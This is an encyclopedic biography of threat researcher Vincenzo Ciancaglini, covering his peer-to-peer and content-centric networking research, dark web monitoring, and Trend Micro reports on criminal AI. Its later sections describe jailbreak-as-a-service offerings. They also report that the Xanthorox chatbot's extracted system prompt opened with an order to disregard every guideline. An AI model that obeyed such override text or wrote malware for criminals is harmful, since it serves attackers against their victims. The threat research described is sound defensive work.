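# Vincenzo Ciancaglini, threat researcher on cybercrime and AI

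## Education and research on peer-to-peer networks, to 2013

Vincenzo Ciancaglini is a network engineer and computer scientist who has worked at the security company Trend Micro since 2012. As a threat researcher, he studies attackers, their tools and their markets so that defenders can prepare. He, his colleague David Sancho and others have documented how criminals use artificial intelligence. Large language models (LLMs) and AI agents matter most in that work. LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are AI systems trained on text that produce text and code. In an AI agent, a model takes actions through software tools as well as answering. Ciancaglini's first research was on a different subject, peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary computers exchange data directly, without a central server.

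A speaker biography from the security conference HITB describes his early career. He holds a master's degree in telecommunications engineering from the Politecnico di Torino and another in electrical engineering, with a focus on wireless systems, from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. For several years he was a developer at a travel IT company in Sophia Antipolis, a technology park near Nice, where he helped set up a research and innovation lab. His job there was to analyse new technologies and their business potential.

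He stayed in Sophia Antipolis for his doctorate, from 2009 to 2013, at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science research, and joined Trend Micro before he had finished. According to his biographies from HITB and MIT Technology Review, his thesis was on making peer-to-peer networks work together and on next-generation internet protocols. The degree probably came from the University of Nice Sophia-Antipolis, which a 2013 conference poster lists beside INRIA as his affiliation. His papers from these years cover both subjects, and Luigi Liquori co-wrote papers on each. Liquori led INRIA's LogNet team, according to slides by Marinković (2009), who had spent three months there as an intern.

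### Linking separate overlays

An overlay network is a network of programs that keep their own links and addresses on top of the ordinary internet. Many overlays are distributed hash tables (DHTs), which spread one large index over all the participating machines, or nodes. A hash function turns an item's name into a number that determines which node stores the entry. Any other node can find the entry by passing a query from node to node, with each hop bringing it closer to the right address. In Chord, a standard design, the addresses form a ring, and the number of hops grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes.

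All of this works only within a single overlay. Ciancaglini, Liquori and Ngo Hoang (2011), in *Towards a common architecture to interconnect heterogeneous overlay networks*, illustrated this limit with the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent. BitTorrent programs can use a DHT to find other users, but that DHT has two incompatible versions, both derived from the Kademlia design. Someone searching in one version cannot find files that only users of the other have.

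Other groups had already tried to connect separate overlays. Some had proposed dedicated gateway machines, but these attract load and attacks, and the connection is lost when they fail. Others had proposed merging the overlays, which involves considerable overhead to rearrange addresses and data and is impossible when the overlays differ in design. Large overlays can also perform badly under real network conditions, so a federation of small ones might do better than a single large one, provided that queries could cross between them.

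*Synapse* (Liquori, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2010), a paper with Ciancaglini as the fifth of six authors, proposed sending queries through machines that belong to more than one overlay at once. An earlier protocol, *Babelchord*, had done this only for Chord networks, with a node that belonged to several networks passing each lookup on to all of them. Synapse extended the idea to overlays of different designs.

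For example, two Chord rings, A and B, each have addresses from 0 to 63. Ring A has nodes at 5, 14, 27 and 50, and ring B has nodes at 9, 30, 44 and 60. One machine belongs to both rings, as node 5 in A and node 30 in B. The user at node 50 in A wants a file whose entry exists only in B.

1. Ring A's hash function turns the file's name into 12. The next node on the ring after 12 is node 14, so the query sets out for node 14, by way of node 5.
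2. Node 5 forwards the query to node 14 as usual. Node 14 has no entry for the file, and in an ordinary overlay the search would end there.
3. Node 5 is the shared machine, so it also starts a search in ring B. There the number 12 is useless, because B has a different hash function. The shared machine needs the original name, which B's function turns into 41.
4. In B the query goes from node 30 to node 44, the next node after 41. Node 44 has the entry and returns it to the shared machine, which sends it back to the user at node 50.

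The original name is a problem because nobody can simply work it out from the number 12. Liquori and colleagues distinguished "open" overlays, whose protocol can adapt to Synapse, from "closed" ones, whose protocol cannot be changed. In an open overlay, the query can carry the name along with the number. In 2011, Ciancaglini and colleagues described a workaround for closed overlays. When a query passes through the shared machine, that machine contacts the sender directly with a list of the overlays it can reach, and the sender replies with an encrypted request containing the name. This works only if the sender also runs Synapse and the query shows where it came from.

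If the query in the example had missed node 5, it would never have left ring A. The scheme's usefulness therefore depends on how many machines are shared and how many overlays each of them joins. In the 2010 simulations, between 1% and 50% of nodes were shared, and each shared node joined an average of 2 to 20 overlays. An average of two was enough for nearly complete searches, a result that Ciancaglini and colleagues later called "somewhat unexpected". A low number is also convenient because a shared machine has to maintain a separate set of connections for each overlay. With 10,000 nodes, the average lookup never took more than 14 hops, and the hop count still grew logarithmically, as in plain Chord. These runs were something of a worst case, because the nodes kept no record of the gateways they had come across, and a query crossed to another overlay only if it happened to reach a gateway.

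The team also ran a prototype on Grid'5000, a French experimental platform of linked computer clusters, where it joined many Chord networks. Liquori and colleagues concluded from the simulations and experiments that the number of messages Synapse sends and the amount of data it stores grow at about the same rate as in the networks it connects. They also found that when an overlay splits into disconnected parts, queries can get around the break through shared machines.

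In the 2011 paper, on which he was first author, Ciancaglini and his co-authors made crossing between overlays depend less on chance. Each Synapse node now keeps a table of known gateways, sorted by the overlays they belong to, and can send a query straight to one of them. This adds two hops to an ordinary search in the foreign overlay, one on the way out and one on the way back. If no known gateway belongs to the target overlay, randomly chosen gateways forward the request until it reaches one that does or hits its forwarding limit. An application can also choose how widely to search, for example by picking a few overlays at random or by sending several copies of a query into each. In an example from the paper, a machine that starts with one overlay and one known gateway discovers a second gateway during its query and gets answers from three overlays.

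A hostile node in a peer-to-peer network can infer what another user is doing from the traffic that passes through it. Ciancaglini and colleagues argued that Synapse makes messages harder to trace, because any message in an overlay might have been sent on behalf of someone outside it. To defend against false data, an application could also store the same item in several overlays and accept the answer that most of them return. The researchers based these arguments on the system's design. They had not yet measured the message traffic or how well the system copes when nodes constantly join and leave, and they listed both as further work.

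In 2010, Ciancaglini, Liquori and Laurent Vanni wrote *CarPal*, a proof of concept that let members of a school or company share car journeys through a DHT. Linking the DHTs of nearby communities made it more likely that a passenger would find a driver, since people who live near one another tend to make similar journeys. A second prototype linked the digital catalogues of cultural institutions, each of which kept control of its own documents.

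There was still no evidence that the general version worked. Ciancaglini, Liquori and colleagues (2012), in *An Extension and Cooperation Mechanism for Heterogeneous Overlay Networks*, presented the system as a framework on which others could build applications, and tested it in simulation and by deploying a client. Even with the simplest routing, queries could reach every overlay in the federation. Each overlay continued to maintain its own links, while the gateways carried requests between overlays.

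The most detailed measurements are in the 2013 poster by Ngo Hoang, Liquori and colleagues, *A Backward-Compatible Protocol for Inter-routing over Heterogeneous Overlay Networks*. They tested a variant of Synapse that organised the gateways into an overlay of their own instead of a loose web. The tests ran on Grid'5000 with 20 overlays of 50 nodes each, using only Chord in one set of runs and a mixture of Chord, Kademlia and Gnutella in another. Nodes stayed online for between 15 minutes and an hour on average. Once 10% of the nodes were full gateways, more than 95% of lookups across overlays succeeded. A successful lookup took about 2.6 hops between gateways when 6% of nodes were gateways and about 3.3 when 40% were.

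This required the full gateways to handle far more traffic than an ordinary node. A lighter kind of node, which stayed in one overlay and kept a list of gateways, sent only about three extra messages a minute. Most nodes needed no new software, but they could search only their own overlay. A thousand nodes is small for a peer-to-peer system, and larger systems were left to later work.

Ciancaglini co-authored one more Synapse paper, published after he left INRIA. *Analyzing the exhaustiveness of the Synapse protocol* (Marinković, Ciancaglini and colleagues, 2015) formally describes the protocol and analyses how complete its searches are, which the 2010 team had estimated by simulation.

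### Live television over a network of names

Ciancaglini's other line of work was on content-centric networking (CCN). Unlike Synapse, which ran on top of the existing internet, CCN would change how the internet itself delivers data. Today's internet carries packets to a particular machine, so a user who wants a video must first be directed to a server that has it. In a CCN the user's machine requests the video by name, and any node along the way that has a copy can reply.

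A CCN router first looks for the requested data in its cache and, if it is there, sends back a copy at once. Otherwise it checks a table of pending requests. If it has already forwarded a request for the same data, it records where the new request came from and forwards nothing. If there is no such entry, it consults its forwarding table and sends the request on towards a likely source. The data comes back along the same path, and each router sends a copy to every requester listed for that data in its pending table.

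In the 2013 paper *CCN-TV*, Ciancaglini, Piro and colleagues designed and simulated a live television service for such a network. Live video is hard to deliver because it comes in small chunks, and a chunk that arrives after its moment on screen is useless. The viewer's machine requests each chunk separately, by broadcaster, channel and number, and keeps up to ten requests open at a time. It requests new chunks only as earlier ones arrive or expire, which stops it from flooding the network.

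Two situations needed exceptions to the normal CCN rules. The first was when a viewer had just switched channel and needed the start of the latest complete picture. A cache might supply an old one, so the first request carries a unique number that takes it past the caches to a live source. The second was repeated requests for lost chunks, which routers would normally hold back as duplicates. The authors marked these as retransmissions, which routers forward unless they have the chunk cached.

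For the simulation, they used the layout of GEANT, the network that links European research institutions, with 22 routers, one server offering five channels, and 21 viewers. Half of the viewers stayed on one channel, and the other half switched every 15 seconds on average. They varied the capacity of the links (40 or 100 megabits per second), the delay before playback (10 or 15 seconds), the wait before repeating a request (1, 3 or 5 seconds) and the caching policy, including runs with no cache. Each run covered 60 seconds.

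Slower links lost more chunks, and a longer playback delay saved some of them. Waiting longer before repeating a request reduced the number of requests but slightly increased the losses, because some replacements arrived too late. The paper rated the resulting picture quality at four or better on the usual scale of viewer opinion, which is good enough for almost everyone.

The cache, usually one of the main attractions of CCN, reduced losses only a little, because people watching the same live channel want the same chunk at nearly the same moment and soon afterwards nobody wants it. Ciancaglini and colleagues credited the table of pending requests instead. If all 21 viewers watched one channel in step, the server would ideally receive one request per chunk rather than 21.

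The evidence is stronger for the first half of that conclusion than for the second. The runs without a cache tested caching directly, although the caches were small. Each held up to 100 chunks of 10 kilobytes, or about eight seconds of a single channel at 1,000 kilobits per second, which is less than the shorter of the two playback delays. No run removed the table of pending requests or sent the same channels over the ordinary internet for comparison, so the table's benefit is a plausible inference from how the routers work. The authors called their results preliminary and planned a closer study of both the cache and the table, with more viewers and more channels.

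## Trend Micro, the dark web and the first report on criminal AI, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 Ciancaglini joined Trend Micro's Forward-Looking Threat Research team. According to his 2015 biography from HITB, its members work in many parts of the world, scouting new technology and studying how cybercrime may develop in the coming years. According to a later biography from ONE Conference, a Dutch cybersecurity event, the team looks three to four years ahead. Its papers therefore include forecasts as well as findings.

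In 2015 his job was to build data-analysis prototypes that could identify targeted attacks, and to research encrypted networks and the internet of things (everyday devices with a network connection). By 2020, according to HITB, it also included analysing underground forums and looking for flaws in connected devices. On 26 July that year he gave a talk at HITB Lockdown 002 with Philippe Lin, Roel Reyes, Joey Costoya and Morton Swimmer.

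Three colleagues appear repeatedly in his publications from this decade. Marco Balduzzi, who has a doctorate in system security and spent nearly ten years in the team according to The Org, built a dark web monitoring system with him. Robert McArdle co-wrote their 2013 paper on the subject and managed Trend Micro's side of the 2020 report on AI. By then McArdle was the team's director for cybercrime research, according to Manila Bulletin's *Trend Micro PH goes virtual with its annual DECODE cybersecurity conference* (2020). David Sancho, who Infosecurity Magazine says has investigated cybercrime for more than 20 years, co-wrote the AI report and the later studies of criminal chatbots.

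### Finding and sorting hidden sites

The deep web is everything online that search engines do not index, including ordinary pages behind a login. The dark web is the small part of it that people can reach only through anonymizing software, usually Tor. Tor wraps a request in several layers of encryption and passes it through a random series of volunteers' machines. Each machine removes one layer and can identify only the machines immediately before and after it. Tor can also hide the location of a website, whose address then ends in .onion.

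A user's software finds such a site by looking up its contact details in a distributed hash table, the kind of shared index that Ciancaglini had studied for his doctorate. In *Deepweb and Cybercrime* (2013), Ciancaglini, Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out that researchers, like anyone else, can run some of the machines that store the index and count the requests that reach them. The counts show which hidden sites are gaining visitors, but not who the visitors are.

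Ciancaglini was the first author, and his co-authors were Balduzzi, Max Goncharov and McArdle. They examined the anonymous networks Tor, I2P and Freenet and several alternative domain name systems, and found that only Tor had attracted criminal marketplaces of any size. They then compared prices on 17 Tor sites with those in a sample of offers on Russian underground forums, which are on the ordinary internet but may admit only trusted members. A stolen credit card cost $68.80 on average on Tor and $23.70 on the forums. The forums also had more digital goods for sale, while fake documents and counterfeit money were easier to find on Tor.

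The authors attributed the forums' larger trade partly to reputation. A fully anonymous seller has difficulty proving a record of honest deals, and fraudsters on Tor could copy an entire marketplace under another scrambled address without many buyers noticing. The explanation is plausible, but the price gap is only a rough estimate. The Tor average comes from seven sites whose prices ranged from $10 to $150, and all the figures are asking prices.

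Even the size of the largest market was uncertain. The FBI had just closed Silk Road, a Tor marketplace known mainly for drugs. An academic paper had estimated its 2012 income at $22 million, which Ciancaglini and colleagues called far too low because the FBI put its total sales at about $1.2 billion. The two figures are not really comparable, because the FBI's covered two and a half years and converted every bitcoin at the late-2013 rate, which was many times the 2012 rate. Ciancaglini and colleagues correctly predicted that new large marketplaces would soon appear. By 2015, Trend Micro's *Going Deeper* listed Agora, Evolution and Silk Road 2.

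Several of the monitoring methods in the 2013 paper were already in use. *Cybercrime in the Deep Web* (Balduzzi and Ciancaglini, 2015) described the Deep Web Analyzer, the system that grew out of them. It gathered addresses from Trend Micro users' web traffic, Twitter, Reddit, text-sharing sites such as Pastebin, published lists of hidden sites, and the public statistics of gateways that let people visit Tor sites without installing Tor. A single gateway then sent each request to the right network, using 64 copies of Tor to share the load.

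For each address that responded, an automated browser loaded the page, took a screenshot and extracted the text, email addresses and links. The system added the links to its queue. Other software identified the page's language, translated the text into English and rated the links for safety. To give an analyst a quick idea of the subject, the system picked out the nouns and grouped those with related meanings, such as "baseball" and "basketball". It then made a word cloud from the 20 groups with the most occurrences.

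In their slides for Black Hat Europe, a security conference in Amsterdam, Balduzzi and Ciancaglini reported 40.5 million recorded events since November 2013, covering 611,000 web addresses on 20,500 domains. More than three quarters of the domains had pages in English, with Russian second and French third. More than 100 domains ran chat servers, which can be used as meeting places for traders or to control infected computers. *Child Exploitation, Assassins for Hire on the Deep Web*, a Dark Reading article about the team's report on the data, *Below the Surface*, put the number of suspicious pages at 8,707.

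These figures cover only sites whose addresses appeared in the system's sources, and sources such as Reddit and Twitter probably favoured English. The researchers bought nothing and vouched only that the sites existed. They suspected that offers of American citizenship for under $6,000 might be scams, and they thought one site for crowdfunded assassinations was a hoax because it listed four targets and nobody had paid in any money.

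On 15 October 2015 Balduzzi and Ciancaglini presented the system at HITB GSEC in Singapore, in a talk with the same title as the Black Hat paper. Besides marketplaces, their examples included leaked personal data, hidden stores of stolen information, malware hosting and botnets (networks of infected computers) controlled through Tor. The system was meant to spot new threats as soon as they appeared.

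### The 2020 report on criminal AI

Five years later the team looked for criminals who were using AI, and found few. Trend Micro, Europol and UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which began with the question of whether anyone had seen criminals abuse AI. UNICRI (2020) announced the report on 19 November. Ciancaglini wrote it with Sancho and Craig Gibson of Trend Micro, Odhran McCarthy and Maria Eira of UNICRI, and Philipp Amann and Aglika Klayn of Europol's cybercrime centre. They drew on a March 2020 workshop whose participants included people from the International Criminal Court and an international cybercrime taskforce.

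The authors distinguished malicious "uses" of AI, in which AI helps a criminal attack something else, for example by improving malware, from malicious "abuses", in which the AI system is itself the target, as when someone hacks a smart home assistant. The difference matters for defence because the maker of an AI system can fix a weakness in it but has little control over what criminals build. The authors did not apply the terms consistently, since they discussed malware that calls on cloud AI services under "abusing", although by their own definition it is a use.

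They looked for AI in malware in two ways. First, they wrote search rules for traces of three popular machine-learning toolkits, TensorFlow, PyTorch and RapidMiner, and ran them over the files in VirusTotal, a large malware-scanning service. Every match was a false positive. Second, they searched Trend Micro's own records for malware that connected to the AI services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud companies, and again found none.

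The second search was stronger, because a program that uses a cloud service has to contact it. The first depended on recognizable text. Its PyTorch rule, for instance, matched only Python files containing "import torch", so it would have missed compiled programs. The authors acknowledged that they could not rule out such malware. Elsewhere they went beyond their evidence, writing that malware developers were plausibly already using AI without anyone noticing.

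Most of the impressive attacks in the report came from security researchers, including DeepLocker, a demonstration by IBM. Targeted malware normally checks whether it has reached the right computer, and an analyst can read that check. DeepLocker hid this check in a neural network that took in details such as location, sound and video. The network produced the key to decrypt the harmful code only on the intended machine, so the code stayed encrypted on any other, including an analyst's.

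What criminals actually discussed was more modest. The authors found only a small number of threads about AI on underground forums, including these:

- XEvil 4.0, a program that used neural networks to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, was for rent at 4,000 rubles (about $54) a week.
- A bot for the music service Spotify played chosen songs from many false accounts to earn royalties, and mixed in other songs so that each account seemed to have a listener's taste.
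- Forum users shared software that learned from leaked passwords how people alter them, for example from "hello123" to "h@llo123".
- One advertisement offered a tool that could clone a voice from a five-second recording.

Some of these posts are weak evidence of crime. In one, someone asked for help with an automated hacking tool, and another was about cryptocurrency trading bots, which are not in themselves illegal.

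The clearest losses came from deepfakes, which are AI-made images, videos or voices that imitate a person. In March 2019 an executive of a British energy firm sent nearly £200,000 to a Hungarian bank account after a fraudster used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. But Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol knew of few such cases. Of the 15,000 deepfake videos that the company Deeptrace had found online by September 2019, 96% were pornographic. The three organisations suggested that other criminals had held back because people soon exposed fakes, convincing ones took considerable skill, and older methods of fraud were cheaper and worked well. They expected deepfakes to require less skill as the tools improved.

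### The forecasts and the advice

None of the forecasts included a date or a number, and many were only claims that something "could" happen. Still, five were specific enough to check later.

The first concerned generated text. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in June 2020. The authors expected criminals to use such systems to write phishing emails in less common languages, to imitate an executive's style from a few samples, and to produce working code without knowing how to program. They thought GPT-3 might be "the next deepfake" in its impact. The three uses are easy to look for, but the authors gave no measure for the overall impact. Chatbots marketed to criminals began to appear in 2023.

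The authors also expected synthetic faces and voices to let criminals get past know-your-customer (KYC) checks on a large scale. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges make these identity checks before opening an account. Many banks made them by video, and the authors had heard of attackers inserting fake identity documents into the live picture. Accounts opened with faked video, or a trade in tools for faking it, would confirm the forecast.

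The authors also expected criminals to sell one another more AI services, because an AI system needs expertise and training data at the start, and a seller can recover that cost from many customers. One of their seven deepfake scenarios was a profitable market in toolkits and made-to-order fakes, which would extend services already sold at modest prices. They assumed that somebody in the criminal market would have to pay to develop the AI.

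The fourth forecast was for malware that can interpret the documents it steals. Existing programs could search a server for strings of digits that looked like phone numbers, but a future one might find the emergency contacts of all the top managers. An analyst who captured such a program could test whether it had this ability.

The boldest prediction was that criminals would soon have tiny drones with facial recognition and a gram of explosive. It is easy to check, but the only support for it was that such drones were in development.

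Other scenarios are much harder to test. The authors speculated that a bank's data scientists could design models that let them trade on inside knowledge without detection. If the method works as described, nobody could tell from an absence of cases whether it is in use. The authors also imagined criminals trapping self-driving cars inside rings of false road markings or detour signs, and claimed that fewer than one vehicle in a hundred would be enough to block traffic. They took the trap from an artwork and gave no calculation for the figure. There was better evidence that altered signs can mislead a car's image recognition. In field tests, a strip of black tape on a 35-mile-per-hour sign made one system read it as 85 in 58% of cases.

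The authors recommended that police and security companies use AI against crime, under ethical rules and effective oversight, and keep assessing new threats. They said developers should build security and privacy into AI systems from the start and test them in controlled environments. They also wanted governments to write rules that do not depend on a particular technology, so that the rules would not need replacing whenever the technology changed. *Report on Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (Riehle, 2021), a summary for the European criminal law journal *eucrim*, gave most prominence to the use of AI for fighting crime.

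This advice left open who should act first and how to measure success. The practical suggestions elsewhere in the report were more useful. A bank should check where a video comes from as well as whether it looks real, since a single internet address that sends identity files with several faces is suspicious however good the fakes are. An employee who gets an urgent call from the boss about a payment should hang up and call back.

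## Criminal chatbots and jailbreak-as-a-service, 2023 to 2025

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the following summer sellers on underground forums were advertising versions of it for criminals. Sancho and Ciancaglini surveyed this market in August 2023 in *Hype vs. Reality* and concluded that generative AI had not disrupted crime as much as it had the technology industry.

Most of what they found was ordinary. Malware authors asked ChatGPT for pieces of code and put them together, much as other programmers did. The seller of GoMailPro, a spam tool used mainly by criminals, announced in April 2023 that it could now draft messages with ChatGPT. Hack Forums, an English-language hacking site, had opened a section called "Dark AI", but people there mainly discussed how to get round ChatGPT's restrictions or what to use instead. The two researchers found no meaningful discussion of open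 models such as Llama and Falcon, which criminals could have adapted for themselves.

They also wrote that AI had "tremendously lowered" the bar to becoming a cybercriminal, because people could now start making malware without knowing how to code. They had less evidence for this claim. Their clearest example of a program written almost entirely by ChatGPT was a bot for the music site SoundCloud, and they gave no case of a beginner producing working malware.

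From about June 2023, sellers also offered criminal LLMs, which are chatbots marketed to criminals as unrestricted, whatever model they run on. Sancho and Ciancaglini tried to work out what each one actually was, mostly from advertisements and forum posts.

| Chatbot | Advertised price | Evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | €100 a month | The seller said he had trained an open model, GPT-J 6B |
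| FraudGPT | $90 a month | Only promotional material and demonstration videos |
| DarkBARD | $100 a month | Only advertisements |
| DarkBERT | $110 a month | Only advertisements; a security company had a real research model of the same name |
| DarkGPT | $200 for life | Only advertisements; the one-off price suggested a simple script |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | A single post, with no customer feedback |
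| Evil-GPT | $10 | A forum user who said he had tested it reported that it needed an OpenAI key |

They thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom model on Hack Forums. But that judgment relied on the seller's account to the journalist Brian Krebs, in which he said he had adapted an existing model. He closed the service on 8 August 2023, complaining of bad publicity.

FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT appeared on one Telegram channel within days of each other, though a team would need months to develop even one such model. By August the channel had removed the advertisements. Sancho and Ciancaglini suspected that the products just passed questions to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts. Even so, one forum user pointed out that Evil-GPT might be a bargain if the $10 price included someone else's OpenAI key and instructions that got past the safeguards. The researchers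 expected criminals to build such services.

### Selling access to other companies' models

By the next spring they had found several. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, which Ciancaglini and Sancho published in May 2024, named the business "jailbreak-as-a-service". (TrendAI is the brand that Trend Micro now uses for its enterprise security business.) A jailbreak is input that gets a model to answer requests its maker has trained it to refuse. Sellers seemed to have given up training models and were charging for access to commercial ones with a jailbreak already applied. The service had three parts:

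- **Anonymous access.** The customer reaches a commercial model, usually ChatGPT, through the seller's connection, so the company that runs the model does not learn who is asking.
- **Promised privacy.** The seller undertakes to keep the customer's conversations private. The customer has to take this on trust.
- **A maintained jailbreak.** AI companies try to block known jailbreaks with each update. The seller guarantees one that works and replaces it when it stops working, which gives customers a reason to keep paying.

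The sellers of EscapeGPT and LoopGPT openly described their products as jailbreaks. BlackhatGPT's seller presented it as a new criminal model and published videos of it producing malicious code and scam scripts. One video showed the web address the program used. Ciancaglini and Sancho connected to that address and found only a user interface that sent a jailbreak to OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. This evidence was stronger than what they had for most of the chatbots because it did not depend on the seller's claims.

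They also found that criminals used LLMs mainly to write malicious software and improve the messages that trick victims. Translation had been especially disruptive, as the 2020 report had predicted, because it let gangs target people whose language they did not speak.

TrendAI's *Surging Hype* followed in July 2024. Products named WormGPT and DarkBERT were on sale again. Shops sold three versions of WormGPT without explaining how they differed, and Ciancaglini and Sancho could not tell whether the original project had resumed or someone else was using its well-known name. New products included DarkGemini, which could process pictures, and TorGPT, whose seller said it could generate them. The researchers had still not seen a real criminal LLM. They believed many of the new chatbots were jailbreak services, though this time they did not report tracing one to its source.

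Later research supports them on WormGPT. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Rapid7, found that the newer versions shared no code with the original and were often thin layers over commercial or open models.

Ciancaglini also presented this work at EmTech Digital Europe on 16 April 2024, in a session titled *The Booming Business of AI within the Criminal Underground*. It covered the criminal services and some misconceptions about them. He has also spoken at the RSA Conference and at ONE Conference, and his ONE Conference biography mentions the articles on criminal use of LLMs.

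### Three rules of criminal adoption

In the May 2024 report, Ciancaglini and Sancho explained the slow pace of change with three rules about people who commit crimes for money. Criminals want an easy life, with the least work and risk of prison for a given profit. A new tool therefore has to beat their existing tools by enough to make switching worthwhile. They also prefer to change a working scheme a little at a time, because anything unfamiliar brings new risks.

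The authors used these rules to explain why nobody had followed WormGPT with another custom model. Training a foundation model takes a great deal of computing power and skilled labour, while jailbreaking an existing one was cheap and still worked. But WormGPT's seller, by his own account, had adapted a free model, which is far cheaper than training one from scratch, so the cost of training does not explain why others did not copy him. The authors expected a successor to become more likely as adapting models got cheaper and open models improved.

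The rules are more useful for explaining behaviour than for predicting it, because without figures for costs and profits they could account for rapid adoption as easily as slow adoption. The third rule largely follows from the first, since both are about avoiding risk.

They do fit what other researchers saw in 2026. Sophos' *AI in the underground* described criminals who remained sceptical of AI and, like legitimate businesses, were trying to work out how to profit from it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) found that criminals were adopting the same tools as everyone else rather than developing their own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

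### The test of Xanthorox

Xanthorox seemed to be an exception. Its developer announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on dark web forums in February 2025. He said it used custom-built models on its own servers and did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo published their test of it, *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, in November 2025.

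The web version cost $300 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency. The developer had a public website, a YouTube channel and documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub, and he maintained that the product was for ethical hacking and security research.

The researchers asked Xanthorox for things a criminal would want, and it did best at code. They gave it detailed specifications for a program that would run an encrypted payload and a script that would disguise JavaScript. The results followed the specifications and came with clear comments and instructions. The researchers called both effective but did not say how they had checked this.

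Xanthorox was much weaker as a source of information. Trying to turn on internet access produced an error message, so it could not look up companies or people, or summarise what criminals were saying on dark web forums. It lacked information on fairly recent software vulnerabilities and had no stolen card numbers, though it offered to write code for sorting the data that password-stealing malware collects.

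The researchers did not test two features of Xanthorox. They did not try to make phishing sites because the developer threatened to close the account of anyone who did, but they wrote that they knew Xanthorox could make them. They also had no access to Agentex, a version advertised as turning a request for malware into a finished program, and saw only a demonstration video.

They then tried to identify the underlying model. On request, Xanthorox printed its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before a conversation begins. The same text came out in several attempts, and sometimes without a request, so it was probably genuine. It began with an instruction to disregard every guideline, which was in effect a jailbreak. It also gave the model the personality of a flirtatious woman and defined some tools.

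This looked suspicious because someone who runs a model on their own servers should not need a jailbreak. They can retrain the model until it stops refusing, or download one of the many free models that others have already altered this way. A jailbreak is most useful to someone who cannot change the model because another company controls it.

The clue was not conclusive, because sellers may also jailbreak an open model to avoid retraining it. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* described two newer versions of WormGPT that the security company Cato Networks had examined. One used Grok, which xAI provides through its own API, and the other used Mixtral, which anyone can download and run. Both had system prompts that told the model to ignore its rules.

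After the researchers sent Google their findings on Xanthorox, the company confirmed that the service "was accessing our models" in violation of its policy. It did not name a model or say whether Xanthorox also used others.

Sancho and colleagues inferred that the model was Gemini Pro 1.0 because Xanthorox repeatedly named Gemini Pro in its answers and gave 72,000 tokens as the amount of text it could handle at once. Language models are often wrong about what they are, however, and the researchers did not show that the figure matched that version. They thought the fine-tuning served mainly to remove refusals and add the personality, but this account has the same weakness because they got it by asking Xanthorox to summarise its own training data.

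They suggested that Google's role could also explain the missing internet access. A service that secretly uses another company's model has to avoid attention, and requests to browse criminal websites might expose it. This is plausible, but the feature may have been broken.

The article also promotes a Trend Micro product. It argues that model providers are likely to notice detailed malicious requests, then recommends the company's filter for detecting such requests and the answers to them, but gives no test results for the filter. The investigation also used the company's forthcoming AI Scanner. Trend Micro therefore had a commercial interest in the argument about detection, though this does not affect Google's confirmation.

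### Do criminals depend on commercial models?

Sancho and colleagues concluded from the Xanthorox case that malicious developers had "little choice" but to jailbreak commercial models, because models that people could run locally still did not match ChatGPT or Claude.

Several later cases support them. Trend Micro's January 2026 follow-up, *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, described a market that had consolidated around long-lasting jailbreak services. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. In August, Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* covered research that traced the subscription chatbot Kriminal.ai to Grok. Kriminal.ai had a public price list and appeared in Google's search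 results.

Some criminals use commercial models without going through a jailbreak-as-a-service seller. Lawfare described a single hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. Rapid7 found a trade in stolen AI accounts and API keys, which let criminals use capable models at the victim's expense.

The best evidence against the claim comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks in 2026. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A criminal willing to wait about half a year can therefore run a capable model without any company monitoring its use.

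There are signs that some already do. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* found that individual attackers were increasingly running automated tools on their own machines in the first half of 2026. In July 2026, the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models with labels advertising a lack of safeguards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. People had downloaded them over 22 million times in 30 days. The count does not show how many of those people were criminals.

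Advertisements are a poor guide to which models criminals use. In *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, Markovic (2026) reported in September on Luciferus, a subscription service marketed to people who would otherwise jailbreak ChatGPT and Claude. Xanthorox's developer had also claimed that it did not rely on commercial models.

Investigators are also more likely to discover the use of commercial models, because the provider can check its records, as Google did. A model running on a criminal's own computer creates no provider records, so the known cases probably overstate how much criminals depend on commercial providers. "Little choice" may have been a fair description of the market for general-purpose chatbots in 2025, but it was too strong by late 2026. The evidence is much better for the narrower claim that criminals rely on models other people have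 built.

### The forecast of May 2024

Ciancaglini and Sancho had also written in *Back to the Hype* that truly disruptive attacks using generative AI were already possible but would probably not become widespread for another 12 to 24 months, which meant no earlier than some point between May 2025 and May 2026. They did not define "disruptive" or "widespread", so whether the forecast was correct depends partly on how one reads those words.

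At the end of that period, criminals were using AI widely but mostly for familiar work. Rapid7 reported in June 2026 that attackers had not taken up fully autonomous hacking as expected and were instead using AI to draft phishing messages, translate, fix code and sort stolen data.

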